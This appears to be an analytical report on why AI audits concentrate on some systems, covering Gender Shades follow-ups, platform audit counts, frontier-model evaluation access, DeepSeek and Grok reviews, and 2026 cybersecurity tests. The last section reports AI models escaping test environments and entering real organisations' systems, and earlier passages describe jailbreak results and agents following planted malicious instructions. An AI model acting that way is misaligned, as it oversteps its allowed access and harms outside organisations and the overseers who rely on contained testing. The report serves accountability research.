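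Two well-known adverse findings were followed by very different numbers of audits. In 2016 ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending was biased against black defendants. Scholars responded by writing extensively about how to define fairness, but Bandy found only one later study that audited a risk-assessment tool for discrimination, and it used data from Catalonia. By contrast, four more audits of image recognition appeared within a year of the 2018 Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software, which the next section covers.

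Access may account for the difference. A researcher can cheaply buy use of a commercial face-analysis service and send it thousands of photographs, but cannot do the same with a tool that courts run on defendants. If so, a flag leads to further audits only where reviewers can access the system. Two cases are too few to establish that, and the count for the court tool may be too low because Bandy left out journalism and set aside 16 papers on theory or methods, some of which may have re-examined ProPublica's data.

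The image-recognition audits also suggest that a finding about one system can lead reviewers to audit others of the same type, which raises coverage. Three of the four audits covered Amazon, Google, Clarifai, Microsoft and IBM. Of these five companies, Gender Shades had tested only Microsoft and IBM. Anyone counting repeat audits by organisation would miss this increase in coverage and would probably treat the three studies as more evidence of concentration.

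### Search engines and the English language

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to 176 audits published by the end of 2024. They included only systems that members of the public can use directly, which excludes most software used by police and courts. The field had grown from fewer than five audits a year before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. The imbalances that Bandy had found remained, and some had grown. Search, for instance, rose from 40 percent of the earlier audits to 44 percent of the larger set.

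Some audits cover more than one platform, so the figures below add up to more than 176.

| Type of platform | Number of audits |
|---|---|
| Search engines | Google 67, Bing 16, DuckDuckGo 10, Yandex 9, Yahoo 8, Baidu 4 |
| Video and social media | YouTube 31, Twitter 14, Facebook 13, TikTok 5, Instagram 2, LinkedIn 2 |
| Other | Google News 7, ChatGPT 7, Amazon 6, Spotify 3 |

Prominence could explain some of these counts well. Google has been audited more than any other search engine, and YouTube more than any other social platform. ChatGPT is a better example because it had no audit history when OpenAI released it in late 2022. Within about two years, it had received more audits than Amazon's shop had since 2012. The true number is probably higher, since Urman and colleagues note that people who test generative AI often don't call their work algorithm auditing.

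But DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, has five times as many audits as Instagram, which access can explain and prominence cannot. Anyone can query a search engine, and a script written to collect results from Google needs few changes to work on DuckDuckGo. Instagram shows each user a different feed behind a login. Bandy suggested that the legal risks of automated data collection kept researchers away from social media, and automated collection is by far the most common method in both reviews. Companies themselves ran a large share of the few audits of platforms that outsiders can't easily access. Alibaba ran the only audit of Alibaba, and LinkedIn ran one of the two audits of LinkedIn.

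Public platforms also allow a comparison in which access is nearly constant, since a researcher can technically query Google in Hindi as easily as in English. Yet 132 of the 175 audits for which language mattered examined English content, five examined Chinese and none focused on Hindi. The United States was a setting for 100 of the 176, and Germany came second with 24. The system is often the same one, so differences in technical access, prominence or past findings can hardly explain this pattern. Researchers seem to choose content in languages they can read. More than half of the papers had an author at an American institution, but authors' locations don't always match the countries studied. Swiss institutions contributed to 15 papers, none of which focused on Switzerland.

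Audit counts can therefore overstate coverage. A platform with 67 audits counts as covered, but its Hindi users may be no better protected than users of a platform with none. Repeating tests in English would not reveal faults in how the platform handles Hindi.

There are also signs of correction. Urman and colleagues found that the range of platforms had widened, especially since 2021. Bandy had called for more audits of Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn. Twitter rose from three of the original 62 audits to 14 by the end of 2024, TikTok from none to five, and LinkedIn from one to two. Researchers may have followed the advice or noticed TikTok's growth for themselves. The newer search also looked specifically for papers that cited Bandy, so it was more likely to find those that had followed the advice.

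### General-purpose models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, contains the largest count for general-purpose models. It compares what developers reported about the social effects of their models with what others published after release, across seven topics including bias, harmful content, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of the workers who label data.

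Reuel and colleagues chose the models by combining several existing lists, including a transparency index, a monitor of model releases, a popular leaderboard and a report on AI safety in China. They added other developers mentioned in leaderboards and technical reports. This gave 186 reports that developers had published with their models. The researchers then searched topic by topic for later evaluations and found 248 sources. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers testing their own models, and 20 from developers testing both their own models and others'. Apart from leaderboards, the outside sources were mostly peer-reviewed papers.

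Each evaluation received a score from 0 (no information) to 3 (a full account of the method and results). Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77, so most of the detailed evidence about a model comes from outsiders who choose to test it. American models received the most outside evaluations and Chinese models the second most, while models for less widely supported languages and regions received far fewer. Reuel and colleagues conclude that evaluation concentrates on popular models and leaves whole categories under-examined.

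Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have contributed to this pattern, because the lists they started from favour visible models, but they think the effect is still clear. That seems reasonable for the gap between well-known and obscure models, since this kind of search would miss the most obscure models and so understate the gap. It is less clear that popularity is the cause. Developers rarely publish usage figures for closed models, so the researchers inferred popularity from other research and did not measure it alongside the number of evaluations.

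Their figures for individual developers give a rough check. Each outside result counts once, so a paper that tests five versions of a model on one topic counts five times.

| Developer | Outside results | Developer reports in the sample | Results per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 242 | 15 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 216 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic | 184 | 9 | 20 |
| BigScience | 76 | 3 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 66 | 5 | 13 |
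| Ten smaller developers | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Google has more than three times as many results as BigScience, an academic collaboration that released open models, but Google also released more models, and BigScience has more results per report. Public popularity is an unlikely reason, since BigScience was never a commercial rival to Google. Researchers could download its models and test them without permission, and they have had several years to do so. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and still has about 20 results per report, so a developer that sells access through a programming interface can accumulate many results without open weights.

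The counts for the ten smaller developers, one result each, are harder to interpret. Their models may have too few users for an audit to be worthwhile, in which case reviewers are right to leave them alone. Or the models may serve people whom the better-known ones serve badly, and their faults may matter a great deal to those users. A count of results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

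Attention is also concentrated by topic. About half of outside results concern sensitive content such as hate speech. None concerns the working conditions of data labellers, because outsiders have almost no information about them unless the developer discloses it. A model with dozens of results can therefore still be unexamined in important respects.

Reuel and colleagues did not record whether models had been flagged before, so their data cannot show whether a reputation for bias led to more testing or resulted from it.

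### Concentration among benchmarks

The concentration of audits is different from the concentration of the tests that auditors use. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) studied the concentration of tests in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They weighted benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) by citations and by approval from programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the credit among the institutions that created them. The top three institutions held about half of the credit, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89.

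Concentration among benchmarks doesn't measure how evenly they are applied to models. If every laboratory used the same single benchmark on every model, benchmark use would be completely concentrated, yet every model would be tested. In practice, a standard test probably spreads attention across models, because running it on one more takes little extra work, but any fault it misses then goes unnoticed in all of them.

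The exact figure of 0.89 is also doubtful. Cebrian and colleagues give the leading institution a 31 percent share, which alone would add 0.31² = 0.096 to the sum of squared shares, a common index of concentration, yet they report a total of only 0.042. Elsewhere they give 0.675 as the baseline Gini coefficient for benchmark authority. Influence is clearly unequal, but comparing the 0.89 with figures for audits would be unwise.

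Their simulation is more useful here, though it assumes a Matthew effect rather than testing for one. Each new evaluator picks a benchmark with a probability that rises with its past use, raised to the power of 1.5. When almost no new benchmarks were introduced, evaluators nearly all used the same one. Introducing new benchmarks even at a low rate sharply reduced concentration, while penalties for overusing old ones made little difference. New AI models might reduce concentration among audits in the same way, unless reviewers follow the same developer from one release to the next.

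### Testing by permission

Researchers needed no invitation for most of the audits described so far, but they do need one to test a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) before its release or with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that participation in such testing is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also uses them but discloses less, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

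The decision has stayed with the companies since then. In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a frontier company opts in or pays for them, and that the practice depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

Outsiders do little of the testing reported in system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model and its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some receive funding from the companies whose models they help evaluate. The map includes only what developers and funders disclose, and it omits developers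 that publish no system card. Because it covers the more open companies, the average amount of outside testing across all developers is probably lower.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks whether the developer took part, which makes the role of access easier to see. METR is a non-profit that tests how well advanced models can carry out tasks on their own, and it accepts no payment for these evaluations.

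| | Reports | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the developer | 12 | OpenAI in 9, Anthropic in 5 (2 reports cover both) |
| No company involvement | 3 | DeepSeek in 3, Alibaba in 1 (1 report covers both) |

Thirteen of the 15 reports cover a developer that METR had already evaluated, but almost none repeat a model, since nearly every report covers a new release. Judging from the list, the evaluators returned because there was a new model, not because of an earlier finding.

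The pattern of reports closely follows access to the models. Every report on a closed model was done in partnership with the developer. The three reports without company involvement all concern DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone could download. Prominence explains the pattern less well, because the list has no report on a Google model. Access doesn't fully explain it either, because METR says that xAI has also provided access, yet no report on the list covers an xAI model.

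Real risk probably matters too. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors, who cannot cover everything, set priorities by a system's expected risk and by what they would learn, for example whether they could try out a new kind of access. Expected risk favours the most capable models, flagged or not. The prospect of learning more tends to favour developers that already cooperate, since they are more likely to offer deeper access next time. An evaluator who has negotiated one contract and learned one company's systems can also start the next evaluation sooner. Past access could therefore lead to more access, a form of cumulative advantage that doesn't depend on flags.

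Kalkar and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators inside the companies, with privileges like those of employees. This should make the evaluations better informed. But the two companies already appear most often on METR's list, and the gap could widen if the few people able to do such work spend more of their time there. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes.

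Developers can also choose which of their own models outsiders see. In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google explains that its external testing programme reviews the most capable models with the largest jumps in capability. Outside groups therefore tested 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but at the time of the report they had not tested the smaller and cheaper Flash models. Choosing by capability is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but it may be poor at finding ordinary faults that affect many users. An outside group that wanted to examine Flash would have had to do so without the programme's help.

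Where developers control access like this, a high rate of repeat audits may even result from mild reports, the opposite of what the flag hypothesis predicts. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to future models. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back after a mild report and quietly drops one who wrote a harsh one. The public record would show many repeat audits of a developer with few serious flags. To detect this, researchers would need a record of requests that developers turned down, and none of the published counts includes one.

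## Gender Shades: what happened to the companies named and not named

In 2017 several companies sold face-analysis software that anyone could test. A first audit named three of them. Two later audits retested companies that had already been audited and added some that nobody had tested on the same task. We can therefore compare the faults that remained in flagged products with those in products not previously examined.

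The first audit grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini worked on as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. People controlled it by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, its face-tracking software was so unreliable with darker-skinned people that her team needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the installation. Buolamwini, who is black, then submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. Several did not detect a face, and those that did kept getting her gender wrong.

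### The first audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Each product labels a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru considered this division too crude for real people, but it makes errors easy to count.

Existing test sets could hide the problem. In one released by the US government, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The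 three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker".

The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified in spring 2017.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

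Darker-skinned women appeared in 21 percent of the photographs but accounted for at least 61 percent of each product's errors. Photo quality might have explained this, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African photographs, which were sharp and consistent. Each product again did worst with darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors in that group.

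Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies largely for their prominence and accessibility. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares, and all three companies offered a public demonstration. The researchers included Face++ to see whether software developed in Asia would show a different pattern, and left out Google because it had no public gender classifier at the time. An earlier fault also played some part, because one of the three products had failed in the art project.

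### The follow-up

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. They published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a student at the University of Toronto, ran a second audit during a summer internship at the Media Lab (Do, 2019). *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three named companies on 21 August 2018, using the same photographs. It also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos.

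The next table shows the results for darker-skinned women. The last column converts the 2018 rates into numbers of people, out of about 270 such women in the test set.

| | Named in 2018 | Error, spring 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Women misclassified, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 4 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 11 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 46 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.50% | 61 |
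| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.37% | 85 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, already near zero, changed by at most 0.3 points. Overall accuracy also improved at all three, so the companies had not helped one group at the expense of the rest. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and their error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

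A reviewer who chose targets by their record in August 2018 would have gone back to IBM, Face++ and Microsoft, and would have had no reason to suspect Amazon or Kairos. Yet the products from those two unexamined companies now had the highest error rates. Retesting only the three flagged products would have found about 61 misclassified women, or 20 per product. Testing Amazon and Kairos found another 146, or 73 per product, which is more than three times the average for the flagged products. Returning to IBM was still worthwhile, however, because its product was well above that average and misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six.

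A third audit, *Saving Face* (2020) by Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and others, found a similar pattern using a new test set of photographs of 80 celebrities. It covered several tasks besides gender classification. Clarifai, which nobody had audited for gender classification, showed larger disparities than Amazon and Microsoft, which reviewers had tested before.

These results suggest an argument for auditing unexamined systems. An audit gives a developer a measurement that its own tests may have missed, and publication gives it a reason to act. A developer that nobody has audited may have neither. The effect on quality is then the reverse of the Matthew effect, since flagged products improve while the others keep their faults behind a clean record.

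### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini could not choose at random which companies were named, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected how quickly they improved, such as their resources or the age of their software. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, although Amazon was not.

The missing 2017 scores for Amazon and Kairos are a more obvious weakness, because all five companies may have been improving, with these two starting from further behind. Among the three named companies, IBM's error rate fell the least, by 17.7 points. To have improved by as much, Amazon would have had to misclassify 49 percent of darker-skinned women in 2017, about the same as random guessing, and Kairos about 40 percent, worse than any company in the first audit. Both therefore probably improved by less than the named companies did, at least in percentage points,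 but that does not establish that being named made the difference.

IBM's account weakens the causal claim. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, work would have started around the time of the first tests, half a year before IBM received the results. Puri added that IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions directly, including her test set. The audit may have influenced how IBM finished and checked a replacement it would have built anyway.

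Microsoft took longer and referred to Gender Shades when it announced its update, so a causal link is more plausible there. Face++'s improvement is harder to explain because it was the largest, yet Raji and Buolamwini found the company the least responsive in public, although they searched only English-language sources. Its new version came out one day after Microsoft's. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once pressures each of them to keep up. This may have happened here, but two release dates are weak evidence for it.

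Amazon is also an imperfect example of a company that nobody had flagged. In May 2018 civil-rights groups wrote to Amazon about police use of its product, Rekognition, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2018). That summer the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress through Rekognition's face-matching feature. According to Gizmodo, the software wrongly matched 28 of them to criminal suspects. Amazon had therefore been criticized before the follow-up, but for face matching rather than gender classification. If a flag leads a company to fix only the fault it describes, Amazon could still count as unflagged for gender classification.

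The chief executive of Kairos responded publicly to Gender Shades and said that he took the problem personally as a minority founder. Months later, the company nevertheless had an error rate of 22.50 percent. Knowing about the fault in competitors' products was evidently not enough for Kairos to have fixed it in its own by then, though it may have needed more time than a larger company.

### Would the improvement carry over?

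A company could in principle lower its error rate on the same photographs by tuning its software to official portraits of politicians, yet do no better with ordinary pictures. Raji and Buolamwini raised this possibility and called for tests on other balanced sets. No company had received the test set from the researchers before the follow-up, but the photographs came from public websites and the paper explained how to assemble them, and IBM built its own version.

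IBM's replication also shows how much the error rate depends on the scoring method. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 16.97 percent. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label the software rated more likely. In the first audit, IBM's software had lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold may turn some of its mistakes into missing answers. Missing answers are less harmful than mistakes in some uses, but they still leave these women with a worse service.

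Repairs also don't necessarily extend to other tasks. In the 2023 revision of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini cited tests of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These tests show that the problem was widespread after the first audit, but not how much the three named companies had improved at matching, which would require an earlier and a later score for each.

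### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up as soon as it appeared in the news in January 2019. Matt Wood, who was in charge of AI at its cloud division, objected in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the study had tested an outdated version, from before Amazon's significant improvements in November 2018. He said the company had run the new version on more than 12,000 images, with equal numbers of men and women from six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also been unable to reproduce the study's results.

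The objection about the version is fair for the product as it stood in January, but it does little to weaken the comparison, because Raji and Buolamwini tested all five products on the same day in August, when customers were using the older version. If Amazon's later figures are right, they support the argument that scrutiny leads to repairs. The November update came about six months after the civil-rights groups' letter, and Microsoft and Face++ had taken about as long. But Amazon did not report separate results for darker-skinned women, which are needed to compare its test with the audit.

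Wood's second objection was that the researchers had confused two features. Facial analysis describes a face, for example by its gender or whether it is smiling, while facial recognition compares faces to identify someone. Amazon said that the two rely on different technology, so errors in one cannot be used to measure the accuracy of the other. Buolamwini replied, according to Biometric Update, that any system that analyses faces needs to be checked for harmful bias. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told Congress that recognition is one of several facial-analysis tasks and that the others can do harm too, for instance if police use estimates of skin type to profile people.

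A 31 percent error rate in gender classification does not mean that Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect 31 percent of the time, and Amazon was right to resist that reading. But the study measured gender classification and reported it as such, and the distinction does not make the error acceptable in a feature that Amazon was selling. Wood reported that Rekognition had produced no false matches when Amazon compared parliamentary photographs with a million other images at 99 percent confidence, but that test did not measure gender classification, so it does not rebut the study's finding.

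Amazon also complained that the researchers had not disclosed a confidence threshold. It recommended 99 percent for police work. This is probably the most substantial of the technical objections, because thresholds can matter a great deal, as the gap between IBM's two figures shows. But customers were free to ignore the recommendation. A sheriff's office in Washington County that used Rekognition told Gizmodo it neither set nor used a threshold, as Biometric Update also reports.

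Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* describes an open response in which 26 other specialists defended the researchers, rejected Amazon's criticisms and called on the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. The 26 included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

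### Why the follow-up looked further

Raji and Buolamwini already had the photographs, a procedure and earlier scores, so they could easily have retested only the original three companies. They added two others because they wanted to know whether publicly naming a company changes its product, and for that they needed to compare the named companies with some that had not been named. Three of the five tests were still repeats, but the number of companies covered rose from three to five.

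The researchers added Amazon after learning that it was promoting Rekognition to police forces, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Since neither company was chosen at random, their results can't be used to estimate how common the fault was among all the products that nobody had tested. Still, the researchers did not choose Amazon knowing that it would do badly. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes them as surprised by how its product compared with its competitors'.

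This design was practical because adding a company only meant sending the same photographs to one more service. An outside student could therefore test Rekognition more easily than the government's own testing programme at NIST could. NIST's tests required companies to hand over their software, and Amazon said that Rekognition could not run outside Amazon's cloud.

### What later audits chose

Later reviewers did not always follow this example. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, all of which earlier audits had covered. They left out Clarifai, despite its larger disparities in 2020. IBM was unavailable because it had stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020.

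Jaiswal and colleagues' choice of products shows another way one audit can lead to the next. They wanted to know whether performance changes over time, so they needed products with earlier scores on the same images. A system with a baseline is more useful for such a study than one that has never been tested, whether the earlier result was good or bad. This requirement would not have ruled out Clarifai, which also had a baseline, but it gives every audited system a permanent advantage over unaudited ones in being selected for such studies.

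Returning to companies that had already been audited was worthwhile. On the celebrity photographs from *Saving Face*, accuracy in gender classification had fallen slightly, and accuracy in estimating age had fallen by more than 15 percent at both Amazon and Microsoft. The researchers also added visual noise to the photographs to imitate phone filters and poor surveillance footage. With this noise, Microsoft's accuracy differed by at least 30 percent between white and black people on every task. An audited product can therefore develop new faults or keep old ones that the first test did not reach. Reviewers have the strongest reason to look elsewhere when they would otherwise repeat the same test.

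By 2026 the products had changed, and reviewers had started to study which faces AI systems generate as well as how accurately they classify them. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, compared Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 by requesting 1,600 realistic pictures from each, using four neutral descriptions such as "a person" and "someone". Automated software classified the people in both models' pictures as white about 96 percent of the time. The models differed sharply on gender, with women in 94 percent of Google's pictures and men in 71 percent of OpenAI's. The software that assigned these labels is itself a face classifier and may make the kind of errors that Gender Shades exposed, but it would have to be wrong very often to produce results this lopsided.

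Balestrio chose the two generators because they were widely available and likely to influence many other products, and both were sold through programming interfaces. Prominence and access are enough to explain the choice, without assuming that earlier flags played a part. However, Balestrio had previously examined bias in OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this was a repeat audit for both developers, even though the image generators were new. The audit included no generator from a smaller company, so it provides no evidence on whether one would have done better or worse.

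## After a first bad finding: DeepSeek, Grok and the 2026 cybersecurity tests

The face-analysis researchers went back to flagged companies to measure the effects of flagging. Most reviewers have other aims, so their choices may better show what normally follows a bad finding. In three episodes from 2025 and 2026, the first finding has a clear date and the reviews that followed can be traced. If flags concentrate reviews, reviewers should keep returning to the flagged developer while similar systems wait. They should examine similar systems soon afterwards, even those with clean records, if flags spread reviews instead.

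### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Security companies began publishing its faults within days. Cisco reported on 31 January that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests in a test of jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get round a model's safeguards. Cisco ran the same test on five American models. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also has public weights, complied with 48 of the 50 requests. The test included no other Chinese model.

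The table adds later reviews from METR's *Evaluation reports* and from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests capability and security. CAISI did one of these reviews with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Published | Reviewer | Chinese models reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Cisco | DeepSeek R1 |
| 12 February 2025 | METR | DeepSeek-V3 |
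| 5 March 2025 | METR | DeepSeek R1 |
| 27 June 2025 | METR | Models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba (Qwen) |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |
| November 2025 (date of the evaluation) | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai |
| July 2026 | CAISI and AISI | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI |

The security reviews discussed here are a selection. No complete count exists for DeepSeek or its Chinese rivals, so we can't say how much more often reviewers tested DeepSeek. The nearest substitute is Reuel and colleagues' count of social-effects evaluations, in which Alibaba had about three times as many outside results as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reputation may have drawn more security tests, but it didn't make the company the most examined Chinese developer on every subject.

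METR's reports fit the flag hypothesis poorly. The first covered V3, which DeepSeek had released before R1, and all three measured capability rather than the weak safeguards that Cisco had found. R1 had just shown that DeepSeek could compete with American laboratories, which was reason enough to test what its models could do. The first two reports covered only DeepSeek, the third added Alibaba, and METR had published no fourth report on DeepSeek by September 2026.

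CAISI's first evaluation looks more like concentration. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. These gaps matter to anyone building on DeepSeek, but the evaluation included no other Chinese developer, so a reader could not tell whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common among its Chinese competitors.

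CAISI says it chose DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. The developer's country therefore narrowed the choice before anyone considered a record of faults. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek was the obvious place to start because downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The Commerce Secretary also presented the results as proof of American dominance, and the best-known Chinese company was the most useful comparison for that purpose.

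The next targets support this reading, since the reviewers seem to have followed new and capable models from one Chinese developer to another, much as METR moves from one American release to the next. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated it that month and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in 2026.

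Wider testing found faults in newer models too. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. In tests by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. GLM-5.2 did appear potentially more robust against jailbreaking and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, a comparison nobody could make while DeepSeek was the only one tested. Such robustness offers limited protection because, as NIST (2026) points out, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

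The DeepSeek episode can't isolate the effect of the first finding, because R1 became famous and received its first flags within the same two weeks. The ideal test requires measuring a model's prominence before it is flagged, but at that point R1 was only a few days old. A better comparison would need a Chinese model that was equally popular at the time but had passed Cisco's test.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In early January 2026, users were getting it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and the images spread on X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

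The three investigations came within two weeks because all three authorities were responding to the same events. Each was enforcing its own law and could not rely on another to do so, so the timing does not by itself show that reviewers crowd around a flagged system. Only the Commission was clearly returning to a company it had already examined. It had been investigating X since December 2023 and, a month before the scandal, had fined it €120 million, though not over images made by Grok.

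None of these three investigations covered a rival's image generator. A difference in risk may justify that, because Grok could publish its images directly to a large social network, while most rival tools give the image to the user. US politicians did question other companies. In January, a group of senators wrote to Meta, Alphabet and others, as well as X, about their protections against sexualised deepfakes. But a company can answer a letter about its policies without anyone testing its product.

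Nobody has counted how often researchers tested Grok and rival image tools before and after January 2026. Researchers could fairly easily produce evidence now by sending the same prohibited requests, excluding any involving children, to every major image generator and recording the refusals. Until someone has such results for the same period, the Grok case shows that a scandal attracts regulators to the company responsible, but not that it drew them away from other companies.

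### The cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, by contrast, a bad finding about one company clearly led others to search their records. Developers and outside testers measure how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a simulated network. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Several other companies then reported that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

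Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI (2026) and UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The dates for Meta and Google come from news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its past tests and halts new ones |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the company that built the tests in question |
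| 28 July | AISI discovers unsanctioned actions in a test of its own |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of a further case |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI and AISI disclose the cases found by AISI, and OpenAI also discloses Irregular's |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a case |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three cases |

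Anthropic says its search was a direct response to OpenAI's disclosure. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Probably nothing else would have brought these incidents to light that month.

Meta and Google instead learned of their cases from Irregular, an outside testing firm that worked for several of the large developers. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one of its customers. It doesn't name the customer, but the dates point to Anthropic. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July.

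The first disclosure therefore widened the search from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and through Irregular to its other customers. As far as the public accounts show, it did not prompt Meta or Google to review their past tests on their own initiative. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's statement of 5 August, which came after Irregular's warning. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the case to Fortune after the news site The Information had revealed it. Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective.

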